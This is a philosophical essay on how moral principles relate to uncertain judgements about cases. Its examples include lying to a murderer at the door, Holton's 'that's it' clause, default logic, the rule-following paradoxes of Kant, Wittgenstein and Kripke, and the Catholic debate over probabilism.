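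Moral specifications are a problem for the application view because they make it too easy to be certain of a principle. Suppose the householder has credence 0.6 in "never lie" and 0.4 in Constant's principle that we owe the truth only to those with a right to it. She seems unsure of her principles, but she could instead claim to be certain of "do not lie unless the lie is justified" and to have credence 0.4 that a lie is justified when the hearer has no right to the truth. Her doubts and choices would be the same. If the application view accepts this as certainty about a principle, anyone can count as certain of their principles, so the view needs principles with enough factual content to be wrong.

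Some principles fall between the two extremes. Words like "cruel" and "betray" describe an act as well as condemning it, so "do not betray your guest" gives the householder more guidance than "do not wrong him", without needing a list of every way to betray someone. But philosophers dispute whether even these descriptions always count the same way. The particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks nearly all the standard ones can count for an act in one context and against it in another.

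### Exact rules and loose rules

Adam Smith thought that the number of exceptions to a rule depends on the virtue it concerns. In passages from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* quoted by the economics site Econlib, he describes the rules of justice as highly accurate, with exceptions as exact as the rules themselves. For example, a man who owes ten pounds must pay exactly ten pounds when it is due. Smith thought the rule that one should repay kindness had ten thousand exceptions, though it looks just as simple. If a friend nursed you when you were ill, it is unclear whether you must nurse him in return, and for how long.

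Smith compared the rules of justice to grammar, and those of the other virtues to critics' advice on writing elegantly. Econlib aptly compares this with George Orwell's six rules for writers. The first five sound strict, such as never to use a long word where a short one will do, but the sixth is to break any of them rather than write something barbarous. The sixth rule is the prose equivalent of a moral specification. It protects the others from every counterexample, but it relies on the writer to recognise barbarous writing.

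Smith's contrast seems to be one of degree. Aquinas's rule about returning a deposit is clearly a rule of justice, but its exception for an owner plotting against one's country isn't very exact. Perhaps debts look simple because such exceptions rarely arise. The householder's case is also hard to place, because she can't satisfy justice by sitting still when her silence might give her guest away.

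The application view fits Smith's exact rules better than his loose ones. A debtor can be certain that he must pay what he owes and unsure only whether he has miscounted, while someone who is certain that he should be grateful must still decide almost everything about what gratitude requires.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare pointed out that people confuse two properties of principles. A *universal* principle applies to every case of some kind and mentions no individuals by name. A *general* principle, as opposed to a specific one, covers a wide range of cases. "Never lie" is more general than "never lie, except to a murderer who is looking for someone you have hidden", but both are universal. So a principle can contain any number of exceptions and still be universal. Hare thought people also need fairly general principles, because in everyday life they are short of time and information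 and are tempted to make excuses.

Any verdict yields a universal principle. If the householder judges that she should lie, she is committed to the principle that anyone in a case exactly like hers should lie. Given supervenience, her credence in this principle should equal her credence in the verdict, so the principle can't make her any surer of the verdict. The application view requires a principle that she can be certain of *before* she knows the verdict. That principle has to be general enough for her to have learned it from other cases.

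### Reasons that change sides

One way to avoid exceptions is to use principles like Ross's, since a promise still counts even when something else outweighs it. Dancy argues that even these principles can fail. He defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case but no reason at all, or a reason against it, in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates how context can change what a fact is a reason for, using the example of a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Normally, when something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If you know you have taken the drug, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. You then have no reason at all to believe it is red, not even a weak one that is outweighed. Likewise, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to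 do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life.

A similar argument applies to the householder's case. The truth of a reply normally counts in favour of giving it. But "he is in the cellar" would be a terrible thing to tell the pursuer precisely because it is true. Dancy could hold that its truth counts only against saying it. Ross would answer that truthfulness still counts for something, but the guest's life counts for more. They agree that she should lie, so we can't tell from her verdict which of them is right.

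Generalists have a good reply to the argument from holism to particularism, which is that a feature's effect can vary in a regular way. For example, this short, exact rule allows for holism: "If it looks red and you haven't taken the drug, believe that it is red; if you have taken the drug, believe that it is blue." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant arguably gave happiness this kind of variable role, because he thought that promoting it counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the categorical imperative.

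Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principles that happen to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure free of malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasure counts for nothing.

Generalists can also deny that the reason ever changed. They can say the real reason was the whole combination, that the thing looks red, you haven't taken a drug, and the lighting is normal. The reason then stays constant, but reasons that include so much will seldom occur twice, and people will seldom have all of one in mind when they act.

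Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, argue that a wise person can judge reliably in a full range of new cases, and that to do so she must be tracking a finite number of features, which a finite number of other features can strengthen, weaken or cancel in regular ways. Critics respond that this overestimates wise people, since real moral skill may fail in utterly new circumstances, and that people learn plenty in other fields without exceptionless principles. The critics seem right about actual people. An ideally wise person might need to know the complete pattern, but the householder can be a good judge of lies without it.

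Holism therefore doesn't prove that a list of exceptions must be endless. But if holism is true, contributory principles need lists of exceptions too, and allowing that promises are sometimes outweighed isn't enough for Ross to be certain that they always count.

### A clause for everything else

H. L. A. Hart thought that a rule could bind people even if nobody could list its exceptions. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may stay away to look after a person who is dangerously ill. Hart said that there is a rule about keeping promises despite such exceptions, since a rule that ends with the word "unless" is still a rule. But he didn't say what should follow "unless". It can't be a complete list of exceptions, since he thought there wasn't one, and "there is reason not to" would make the rule trivial.

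Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, completes it with a clause he calls "That's it". Applied to the householder, his proposal gives this argument:

1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore, this is wrong.

The clause means that no further facts and moral rules *supersede* the ones in the argument. One argument supersedes another if it includes all the same facts, adds at least one, and reaches an incompatible verdict. "This is a lie, and only a lie will save a life" supersedes the argument above if a true rule permits such lies. In Holton's example, self-defence may make a killing permissible, but not if the killing was unnecessary, unless the killer didn't realise this, but not if he would have realised it with due care, and so on.

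For any argument, we may be able to imagine something that would supersede it, but that doesn't mean anything actually does. If the householder lies to a neighbour out of spite and nothing else is relevant, premise 3 is true and her lie is wrong. Holton also denies that the clause is trivial, because many moral arguments go wrong when people overlook a further fact.

Holton has to restrict the "that's it" clause to relevant facts and rules, or it would protect absurd principles such as "whistling is wrong, if that's it." Whistling is harmless, so whistling on a Tuesday is harmless too. If that rule about Tuesdays can supersede the rule about whistling, and similar rules can do so on other days, then the "that's it" condition is never met and the principle is never false. Holton's definition does mention relevance, but deciding what is relevant is much of what a list of exceptions was supposed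 to do.

The "That's it" clause allows an attractive version of the application view, in which the householder can be certain of premise 2 and doubt only premise 3. Her doubt may be about a fact, if she suspects that the stranger is a constable. But if she knows the facts and wonders whether a true rule permits lying to save a life, she is unsure of a moral principle, though not of premise 2. Her list of principles, like Ross's list of duties, may be unfinished.

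Holton applies the same idea to law, where courts regularly make exceptions without abandoning a rule. A judge can *distinguish* a new case from earlier ones by pointing to a relevant difference. If no court had ever tried a thief who acted under duress, the first judge to acquit one would create a rule that superseded the simple rule against theft. An observer could list every legal rule that exists at a given moment, but the judge can't list every rule she might legitimately create.

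Holton argues that the law can bind judges even if they can always distinguish new cases from earlier ones, because they also have attitudes about which distinctions are legitimate, and these attitudes don't depend on further rules. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that its own precedents bound it, and in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when that seemed right. Holton compares both decisions to resolutions, which make people less willing to reconsider but work only if people already care about keeping them.

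The comparison with law has limits, because a judge's decision helps to make the law, but the householder can't make a lie permissible by deciding that it is. The maxim that the exception proves the rule also fits law better than morality. Holton traces it to Cicero's defence of Balbus, a Spaniard whose Roman citizenship was in dispute. Cicero argued that since Rome's treaties with some other peoples specifically forbade granting them citizenship, the general policy was to allow it. This is a reasonable argument about law, which exists largely because officials accept it. If the householder calls her lie an exception, that is evidence that she believes in a rule against lying, but not that the rule is true.

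Holton accepts that nobody could use his rules as a step-by-step procedure for making decisions, because there is no complete list of them to search. He thinks they are useful after a first reaction, for checking it and justifying it to others.

### Rules that hold by default

One can let the rules defeat one another instead of stating when nothing else is relevant. A *defeasible rule* supports a conclusion that stands unless something in the case defeats it. In 1980, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for such rules, *default logic*. In default logic, adding a fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

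Suppose the householder has two rules:

- *Honesty*: if someone asks you a question, tell him the truth.
- *Protection*: if a truthful answer would cost a life, lie.

The pursuer's question triggers both rules. If she accepts the conclusion of every triggered rule, she ought both to lie and to tell the truth, which is impossible. Standard default logic instead gives her two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which she tells the truth and one in which she lies. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets support, which is that she should do one or the other. That conclusion is true, but it leaves her without a way to decide how to answer the pursuer.

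She can get a verdict by ranking the rules by strength. In *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, Knoks calls a rule *binding* if the facts trigger it and do not trigger a conflicting rule that is at least as strong. The table applies this definition to her two rules.

| Ranking | Binding rules | What she ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is at least as strong as the other | Both | Lie and tell the truth |
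| Equally strong | Neither | Nothing follows |
| Honesty is stronger | Honesty | Tell the truth |
| Protection is stronger | Protection | Lie |

Knoks avoids the impossible result in the top row by assuming that, when two rules conflict, one is at least as strong as the other.

Suppose Protection is stronger, and she learns that her guest is on his way to kill several people. A third rule, "if a lie would lead to several deaths, tell the truth", now applies and is stronger still, so Protection is no longer binding and she ought to tell the truth. Her verdict has changed with the facts, as in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example of the promise, but she hasn't revised any of her rules or found an exception to them.

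This makes the application view look more plausible than it is, because much of the answer depends on the ranking. Suppose she knows all the facts of the original case but has 0.8 credence that Protection is stronger than Honesty and 0.2 that Honesty is stronger. Then her credence that she should lie is 0.8, and all her doubt is about the ranking. If that ranking is a general truth about how much honesty and life matter, it belongs with her principles, as Ross's general claims about weight do.

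### Weights and exceptions compared

Knoks's own subject is belief. Suppose an object looks red to you, but a very reliable friend tells you it is blue. The rules "believe what you perceive" and "believe good testimony" then conflict. One solution is to treat the rules as contributory, meaning that they give only reasons, and the stronger reason determines what you should believe. The other is to add exceptions, called *hedges*, to the rules, as in "believe good testimony, unless you perceive otherwise". Knoks proves that these apparently different views are partly equivalent.

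The translation gives each rule an "unless" clause for every conflicting rule that is at least as strong, stating the condition that triggers the conflicting rule. If Protection is stronger than Honesty, the householder's rules become "if someone asks you a question, tell him the truth, unless a truthful answer would lead to someone's death" and "if a truthful answer would lead to someone's death, lie". These rules give the same verdict without a ranking. Knoks says that the same facts are also reasons in both versions, and that the same facts defeat them.

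One can translate in the other direction by reading the ranking off the "unless" clauses, but this works only for what Knoks calls *regular* hedges, which mention only the conditions that trigger conflicting rules. The drug that reverses colours needs a different kind of hedge. Having taken it stops the object's red appearance from being a reason to believe the object is red, but isn't by itself a reason to believe it is blue. Philosophers call this *undercutting* a reason, as opposed to *rebutting* it with a reason on the other side. Knoks shows that purely contributory rules allow only rebutting, so they can't represent Dancy's example correctly.

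Undercutting occurs in ethics too. The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that lying isn't wrong in a game in which deception is part of the fun. The game removes the point of honesty rather than outweighing the reason for it. Ross similarly treats a promise to the miser as void because of the miser's own lie. A ranking of duties can represent the danger to the householder's guest outweighing her reason to be honest with the pursuer. But if the pursuer's threats void her undertaking to tell him the truth, they undercut that reason, and no ranking can represent this.

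The translation from hedges to rankings also seems to need a condition that Knoks does not state. Suppose the householder can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and has sworn an oath to say nothing. Honesty has an exception for saving a life, saving a life has an exception for oaths, and oaths have an exception for honesty. When exactly two of these rules apply, the hedges give a clear verdict, but no consistent ranking matches all three verdicts, because honesty would have to rank below life, life below oaths and oaths below honesty. Knoks's method would treat all three rules as equally strong, so nothing would follow. Circular exceptions are odd, but they show that hedges can express some patterns that weights can't.

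The result does not show that anyone could list every exception. Knoks doubts that this can be done for the rule about perception. The rule would need clauses for red lights and colour-changing drugs, but also for learning that the story about red lights was a lie, or that someone has given you an antidote. If the list never ends, we are left with "believe what you perceive, unless something comes in the way", which Knoks regards as a generalisation rather than a genuine principle.

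A rule could instead carry a shorter hedge, such as "unless you can justifiably believe that this rule isn't safe to rely on". In Knoks's model, this hedge handles the drug case easily but makes all defeat look like undercutting, as though Walter's word could never be a reason that your eyesight outweighs. It also gives Thomson's problem a new form, since a factual hedge may be endless, while a hedge about justified belief leaves much of the question open. Knoks favours giving rules both weights and a short hedge of this kind, but does not develop a model of this mixture.

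Knoks proves the result only for rules about belief and leaves moral principles to future work. If it also holds for moral principles, it challenges a common argument for Ross's approach. Philosophers often say that only contributory principles can explain why a duty that one rightly sets aside still has effects, such as a duty to apologise to the friend one failed to meet. If regular hedges identify the same reasons as weights do, they should be able to explain this too.

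It would also mean that a householder who knows the facts often can't tell from her verdicts whether she holds one rule with an exception or two rules with a ranking. "Does saving a life count as an exception to honesty?" and "Does saving a life matter more than honesty?" would get the same answer in every case where honesty and saving a life simply conflict. If doubt about the general ranking is doubt about her principles, calling it doubt about an exception doesn't make it doubt about application.

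## Judgement in applying a rule

Even if the householder had a single rule about lying that contained every exception and every general truth about weights, she would still have to decide whether laying the table for one counts as a lie. A longer definition of lying would help only if she could tell whether the case fitted it.

### Kant's regress

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that this problem has no general solution. He called the understanding the faculty of rules and judgement the faculty of applying them. In the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes, judgement is "the capacity to subsume under rules", or to tell whether something falls under a given rule. His argument goes like this:

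1. To apply a rule, a person must tell whether the case falls under it.
2. If a second rule explains how to tell, she must also tell whether the case falls under the second rule.
3. A third rule would raise the same question, and so would every later one.

If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could apply one. Allison (2001), in *Kant's Theory of Taste*, concludes that at some point a person must simply see that the case fits the rule, both when deciding what to do and when finding out what is true.

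Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can exercise but no school can teach. A physician, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules, and even teach them, yet still misapply them. Some lack the talent, and Kant called this lack stupidity, thought it incurable and said it was not unusual among the learned. Others have had too little practice with examples. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement, but he warned that they seldom match a rule exactly and that people who rely on them come to treat principles as rough formulas.

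Kant allowed exceptions for mathematics and for a few basic concepts such as cause, where he thought philosophy could specify in advance what the concept applies to, but "lie" isn't one of them. Achmiz's remark that some judgement can't be reduced to a formula is close to Kant's conclusion, though Kant had a better argument for it.

The regress shows that people apply some rules without the help of further rules, but not that they are in doubt when they do so. A child told to take the bigger pile of sweets can apply that instruction to piles of three and thirty without a further rule or any hesitation. Extra rules can also remove a good deal of doubt. If the householder's rule says that silence is a lie wherever a convention gives it a meaning, as one did for the juror who kept his hand down, she can stop worrying about most silences. So people can still doubt how a fully stated rule applies,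 but how much doubt remains depends on the rule and the case.

The regress also gives no one a reason to be certain of the rule, since Kant's physician might apply a false theory of fever with excellent judgement.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) described a pupil who has learned to write out series of numbers but has been tested only on numbers below 1,000. His teacher tells him to keep adding 2, and after 1,000 he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the instruction as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000".

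The teacher can't refute him with the earlier examples, because they fit both versions. She could give him another rule, such as "always write the next number but one", but he might misunderstand that too. *Ludwig Wittgenstein Investigations*, a set of university lecture notes, makes the same point with the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. A person who realises that these are the squares seems to grasp the series all at once, but understanding what a square is also takes a rule.

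Kant assumed that a rule has correct applications and asked how anyone recognises them. Wittgenstein asked what makes an application correct. Whatever a pupil writes in response to an order agrees with the order on one interpretation and conflicts with it on another. If nothing else determined whether the answer was correct, Wittgenstein wrote, there would be "neither accord nor conflict here".

Wittgenstein thought the paradox about following rules rested on the mistaken idea that a person must interpret a rule before following it. An interpretation only replaces one wording with another, and people can misread the second as easily as the first. So there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and people show this grasp in what they call "obeying" and "going against" the rule in actual cases. A traveller follows a signpost because he has learned the custom of using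 signposts, without first working out a theory of which end of the board to follow.

Similarly, the householder needs no theory to know that "he isn't here" would be a lie, because she grew up among people who call such statements lies. This account works well for clear cases, and it explains why Kant's regress doesn't stop people from applying rules. It helps her less when she lays the table, because people with the same upbringing disagree about whether that is lying. A shared custom can also be bad even when people agree perfectly about how to apply it, as Caesar's Germans may have done with their rules on banditry.

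### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), developed the paradox into an argument that there may be no fact about which rule a person is following. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

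In Kripke's example, a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she ought to answer 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

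She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might point to her dispositions, since she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke replied that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. They also concern what she *would* say, not what she *should* say to be faithful to what she meant. Any feeling or mental picture that accompanies the word "plus" also fails to settle what to do with infinitely many pairs of numbers. The sceptic concludes that no fact settles what she meant by "plus".

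The same argument applies to the householder. Let a *quie* be any lie except one told to a man with a drawn sword. If she has never met such a man or thought about one, everything in her past fits "do not quie" as well as "do not lie". Achmiz assumed that something in her sorts the legitimate exceptions from the others, so that she could have a credence in each candidate for her real rule. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there is no real rule for those credences to be about. This is a much worse problem for the application view than ordinary doubt about a case, because the view requires a determinate rule for her to be certain of.

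Kripke's response, on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to accept that there is no such fact and explain why people may still talk as if there were. A community can say that someone means addition if her answers agree with its own often enough. Similarly, the householder would count as holding "do not lie" if she usually calls lies what her neighbours call lies. This account works for clear cases. But when the neighbours disagree, there is no agreed answer for hers to match, and that is when she most needs her rule to have a definite content.

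Many readers think Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who went on to reject the assumption that produces the paradox. The sceptic's argument also applies to every word. If it works against "do not lie", it works against "maximise utility", and the beliefs of someone who divides her credence between several moral theories have no more determinate content than those of someone who is certain of one. So the argument gives no reason to prefer the rival view.

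### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart's worry about rules was more modest. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have an *open texture*, a term he took from Friedrich Waismann. Such words apply clearly to some things, but no definition can settle every case that may arise. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly excludes a car. Bicycles and roller skates share some features with cars and lack others, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the rule bans them. There may also be cases the makers of the rule never considered, such as a child's electric toy car.

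Hart thought such gaps are unavoidable because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and so can't have fully decided what they want. They had decided that quiet in the park was worth the loss of cars, but not whether it was worth more than a child's pleasure in a toy. When the toy appears, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. Hart said principles of legal interpretation can narrow the gap but not close it, because they are also general rules that need interpreting, which leads to the same regress that Kant described.

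In a 1958 reply to an earlier version of the argument, Lon Fuller doubted that even the clear cases depend on the meaning of a word. In his version of the example, the war memorial in the park is a military truck in perfect working order. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is not clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller thought that nobody can apply a rule, even in an easy case, without some idea of what it is for.

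The householder could face a case as unexpected as the toy car, one that the people who taught her not to lie did not have in mind. Suppose that when the pursuer knocks, her parrot calls out "Nobody home!" in a passable human voice, and she lets him believe it.

### What a borderline doubt is about

Suppose her credence that she has lied is 0.6. If she is unsure only whether the pursuer was deceived, or whether she had taught the bird the phrase for occasions like this, her credence is an ordinary one about a matter of fact, and new evidence could raise or lower it.

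Some philosophers think that all borderline doubts are like this. According to Timothy Williamson, vague words such as "bald" have exact boundaries. These depend on how people use the words, but the dependence is too complicated for anyone to trace. If he is right, either she lied or she didn't, and 0.6 is her credence in a fact she will never discover. The theory fits well with assigning probabilities to such doubts, but it is hard to believe that losing one particular hair makes a man bald.

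Alternatively, she may be unsure what the word "lie" means. If that is a question about English, she could survey speakers. Suppose 60% would call the episode a lie. She would then know how people use the word, but she might still wonder whether she lied. The 60% is a fact about the speakers and need not be her credence in anything. She can also guess whether a court or her mother would call it a lie, but that is a different question from whether she lied. If she is unsure which of two precise concepts her own rule contains, she can divide her credence between them, but then she is unsure which rule she holds, as she was with Achmiz's candidates.

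The remaining possibility is that nothing settles the matter. Ordinary credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If she is sure that there is no fact either way, she has no obvious reason to divide that 1 between "I lied" and "I didn't". Hartry Field has proposed that she should have credence 0 in both. His proposal breaks the usual laws of probability, which logical inductors obey in the long run even for unprovable sentences.

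Betting doesn't reveal the difference. Suppose the householder thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the question of whether she lied has a settled answer of yes, a 0.2 chance that it has a settled answer of no, and a 0.5 chance that it has no answer. A bet pays a dollar if she lied, and the bookmaker refunds the stake if there is no answer. A fair price is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 cents. Someone certain that there is an answer, and 60% confident that it is yes, would pay the same. But that person has reason to keep looking for the answer, whereas the householder thinks there is an even chance that none exists.

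Unlike a judge, the householder can't end this sort of doubt just by deciding. But she may not need to work out whether the word "lie" applies if she knows why lying is wrong. If lying is wrong because it deliberately leaves someone with a false belief, letting the parrot speak for her is about as bad as saying the same thing herself. If it is wrong because it breaks an implicit promise to give one's real opinion, as Ross thought, she may have done nothing wrong, because she has asserted nothing. So a doubt about how to classify a parrot's remark can turn into a doubt about why lying is wrong, which is much closer to a doubt about her principle.

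### Principles that need their cases

Tomlinson (1980), in *The Use of Principles in Moral Reasoning*, argues that this happens with all very general principles, because they get their content from the judgements about cases that they are supposed to guide. His main example is the philosopher Alan Donagan, who tried to derive common morality from one principle. Donagan's derivations have this form:

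1. It is impermissible not to respect every human being as a rational creature.
2. Every act of a certain kind fails to respect some human being as a rational creature.
3. Therefore, acts of that kind are never permissible.

The argument is valid, but most of the difficulty is in the second step. Donagan held that respect doesn't require anyone to tell a would-be murderer where his victim is. Tomlinson asks why not, since a sane murderer is as rational as anybody else. Donagan might answer that the murderer isn't a responsible person. But the murderer is merely irresponsible, unlike small children, who are not responsible because their reason is undeveloped. Tomlinson thinks the harm the truth would do is what really persuades people. In his view, they already judge that the lie is permissible, and they interpret "respect" to match. If he is right, the householder can't use this principle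 to find out what to tell the pursuer, because she needs the answer to understand the principle.

Tomlinson makes a similar complaint about utilitarianism. A sensible person might have four wisdom teeth out at once to avoid four separate operations. It doesn't follow that one person should suffer the equivalent of four extractions to spare four other people one each, because there is no being called "mankind" who gets the benefit. He infers that people have to decide which trades are acceptable before they know what "the happiness of mankind" means. This is less convincing than his criticism of Donagan. A utilitarian who could measure the pains would add them up, and an instruction can be clear even if its results are hard to accept.

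His general argument concerns the principle that one may break a trivial promise to prevent a great harm. He thinks this principle has no exceptions, but that people understand "trivial" only through clear cases, such as a tennis date that one may break to help an accident victim bleeding from an artery. If a new promise is exactly like one of the clear cases, nobody needs the principle. If it isn't, whether it is trivial is an open question that the principle doesn't settle. In his view, one can only compare the new promise with the clear cases and argue from the similarities.

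But a case can differ from all the familiar ones and still be easy. A promise to play badminton isn't exactly like a promise to play tennis, yet no one who understands the example would hesitate over it. So a principle can guide people in cases they have never judged before. Tomlinson's dilemma applies only where a new case bears little resemblance to the familiar ones, or resembles both cases that fall under the principle and cases that don't.

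Allison's reading of Kant makes the objection less surprising in those cases. Kant's later *Critique of Judgment* distinguishes bringing a case under a given rule from finding a rule for a given case. Allison argues that ordinary factual judgements involve both activities. If moral judgements do too, the householder is partly working out what "respect" is as she applies it.

Tomlinson admits that he can't state the rules for arguing by analogy, and that people who agree on no cases will have no rational way to settle their differences. He describes the dispute over whether preferential hiring wrongs the better-qualified applicant as a conflict between interpretations of one principle, respect for persons. That is plausible if the two sides agree about slavery, fraud and most other cases. If they disagreed about those too, they would share little except the phrase "respect for persons". Similarly,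 the householder can be certain of a principle of respect while unsure whether it covers the parrot, but not while doubting most of the cases from which she learned what respect is.

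## Acting when it is doubtful whether a principle applies

Suppose the householder thinks it 60% likely that letting the parrot answer for her is a lie. She is certain that lying is wrong, but that principle doesn't settle what she should do when something is only probably a lie. She needs another rule, and she has to decide while the pursuer is still at the door. Catholic theologians argued for more than two hundred years about what that rule should be. More recently, moral philosophers have had a similar argument about absolute prohibitions.

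### Practical certainty

The theologians distinguished two kinds of doubt. A *doubt of law* is about whether a law exists, is still in force or covers a certain kind of act. A *doubt of fact* is about what is happening in the case. For example, Church law forbade eating meat on Fridays. A traveller who wonders whether the clock has struck midnight on Thursday has a doubt of fact. If he wonders whether a water bird that lives on fish counts as meat under the ban, he has a doubt of law, even if he is certain that the ban exists.

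Theologians generally agreed that nobody should act while seriously doubting whether the act is permissible, since doing so shows a willingness to do wrong. They distinguished *material* sin, doing something that is in fact wrong, from *formal* sin, for which the person is to blame. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* describes their debate as being about how the chance and gravity of a material sin determine whether an act is a formal sin.

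The traveller may never find out whether the bird counts as meat, but he can still become certain that he may eat it. He needs what the theologians called a *reflex principle*, a general maxim about how to act in doubt. The best known was "a doubtful law does not bind", and he could use it like this:

1. It is doubtful whether the Friday law covers this bird.
2. A doubtful law does not bind.
3. Therefore, I may eat the bird.

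If he is certain of both premises, he is certain of the conclusion, and his doubt about the bird no longer matters. The theologians called this *practical certainty*.

Around 1400, the French theologian Jean Gerson used the term *moral certainty* for a very high probability that falls short of proof but is enough to act on. Aristotle had similarly said that practical decisions don't allow mathematical exactness, and lawyers later connected moral certainty with proof beyond reasonable doubt. Without such a standard, a scrupulous person could hardly do anything, because there is nearly always some chance that a law forbids what they want to do. But the term doesn't specify how high the probability has to be.

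### Probabilism and its rivals

In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at the University of Salamanca, argued that people may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This doctrine is called *probabilism*. An opinion was probable if its arguments or its supporters could win the agreement of many prudent people, so two opposite opinions could both be probable, which would be impossible if the word meant "more likely than not". The opinion in favour of the law was called the *safe* one, because nobody breaks a law by obeying it unnecessarily.

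Suppose six respected theologians have good arguments that the water bird counts as fish, but the arguments that it counts as meat are clearly stronger. The main doctrines differ on what the traveller may do.

| Doctrine | When he may follow the less safe opinion | May he eat the bird? |
|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | Never, in its strictest form | No |
| Probabiliorism | If it is more probable than the safe one | No |
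| Aequiprobabilism | If it is about as probable as the safe one | No |
| Probabilism | If it has solid support | Yes |
| Laxism | If it has even slight support | Yes |

If the case for calling it fish were the stronger one, only the strictest tutiorists would still forbid the meal. The Irish theologian John Sinnich, for example, held that people may not follow even a most probable opinion against the law. Rome eventually condemned both laxism and absolute tutiorism.

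Alphonsus Liguori, who had earlier defended probabilism, adopted aequiprobabilism around 1762. In his version, the answer depends on more than probability. Suppose the clocks leave the traveller with a credence of 0.5 that it is Friday. If the question is whether Friday has begun, he may eat meat, because it is doubtful whether the law has come into force. If the question is whether Friday has ended, he may not, because the law was in force and he would need a better reason to think it had lapsed.

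The probabilists' main argument was that a law binds people only if the lawgiver has made it known. If learned people have solid reasons to deny that the law covers the bird, the lawgiver hasn't made that part of it known, so it doesn't bind. The aequiprobabilists replied that this shows only that the lawgiver has *probably* not made it known well enough, which leaves open whether it binds. The argument also suits some principles better than others. It seems natural that the Church must announce its rules about meat. But if lying is wrong because of what it does to the person deceived, the householder isn't excused because the rule's application to parrots was never made clear to her.

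### Pascal's attack

Blaise Pascal thought that probabilism let people do whatever they liked. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), a fictional Jesuit explains that one respected author is enough to make an opinion probable, and that someone who can't sleep without supper needn't fast. Pascal was defending the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, and he chose his examples to embarrass their Jesuit opponents.

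His objection is strong if a single author's approval is enough. If 100 theologians each have an independent 3% chance of approving some bad excuse, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A penitent who keeps looking will therefore nearly always find permission.

Probabilists had a fairly good answer. On the prevailing view, an opinion needed the support of five or six learned and prudent theologians who had reached it independently. In the imaginary example, the chance that six or more approve the excuse is only about 8%. Probabilists also required solid arguments, and they did not let a person rely on other people's opinions if he himself regarded the safe view as morally certain. But many made an exception for a theologian of very great authority, whose support alone could make an opinion probable. Pascal could still attack that exception, and his letters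 did lasting damage to probabilism's reputation even though Rome condemned them in 1657.

The probabilists also did not allow someone to follow two opinions together if doing so was certain to break a law, even if each opinion had enough support to be followed alone. For example, late on a Friday night, a priest who has not yet said Compline, the last prayer of the day, might eat meat because Friday has probably ended, or put off Compline because Friday probably has some time left. If he does both, he is certain to break one law or the other.

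### The deer and the man

A hunter sees something moving in the bushes. It is probably a deer, but it might be a man. The hunter must hold his fire until he is sure. No serious probabilist accepted that he could reason like the traveller and shoot because it is doubtful whether the law against killing people covers this shot, and a doubtful law does not bind.

Probabilists said their doctrine applied only when the sole question was whether an act was lawful. If the traveller follows good advice about the bird and the advice is wrong, he has broken a law in good faith and nobody is worse off, but a hunter who shoots in good faith can still kill the man in the bushes. Probabilists also refused to apply the doctrine where some result had to be secured. A priest could not use a doubtful form of a sacrament when a certain one was available, and a man who was unsure whether he had paid a debt had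 to pay at least in proportion to the doubt. If it is as likely as not that he still owes £100, he should pay £50, a kind of compromise that isn't open to the hunter.

They did not draw the line between law and fact. The traveller's doubt about the hour is a doubt of fact, and probabilists let him eat because they thought it could be reduced to a doubt about whether the law was in force. Doubts of law can also endanger others. Suppose the hunter clearly sees a poacher and wonders whether he may shoot poachers. If the established rights of other people rule out relying on probability, the approval of six theologians does not permit him to shoot. Some of the most damaging passages Pascal quoted came from writers who thought it probable that a gentleman was permitted to kill to defend his honour.

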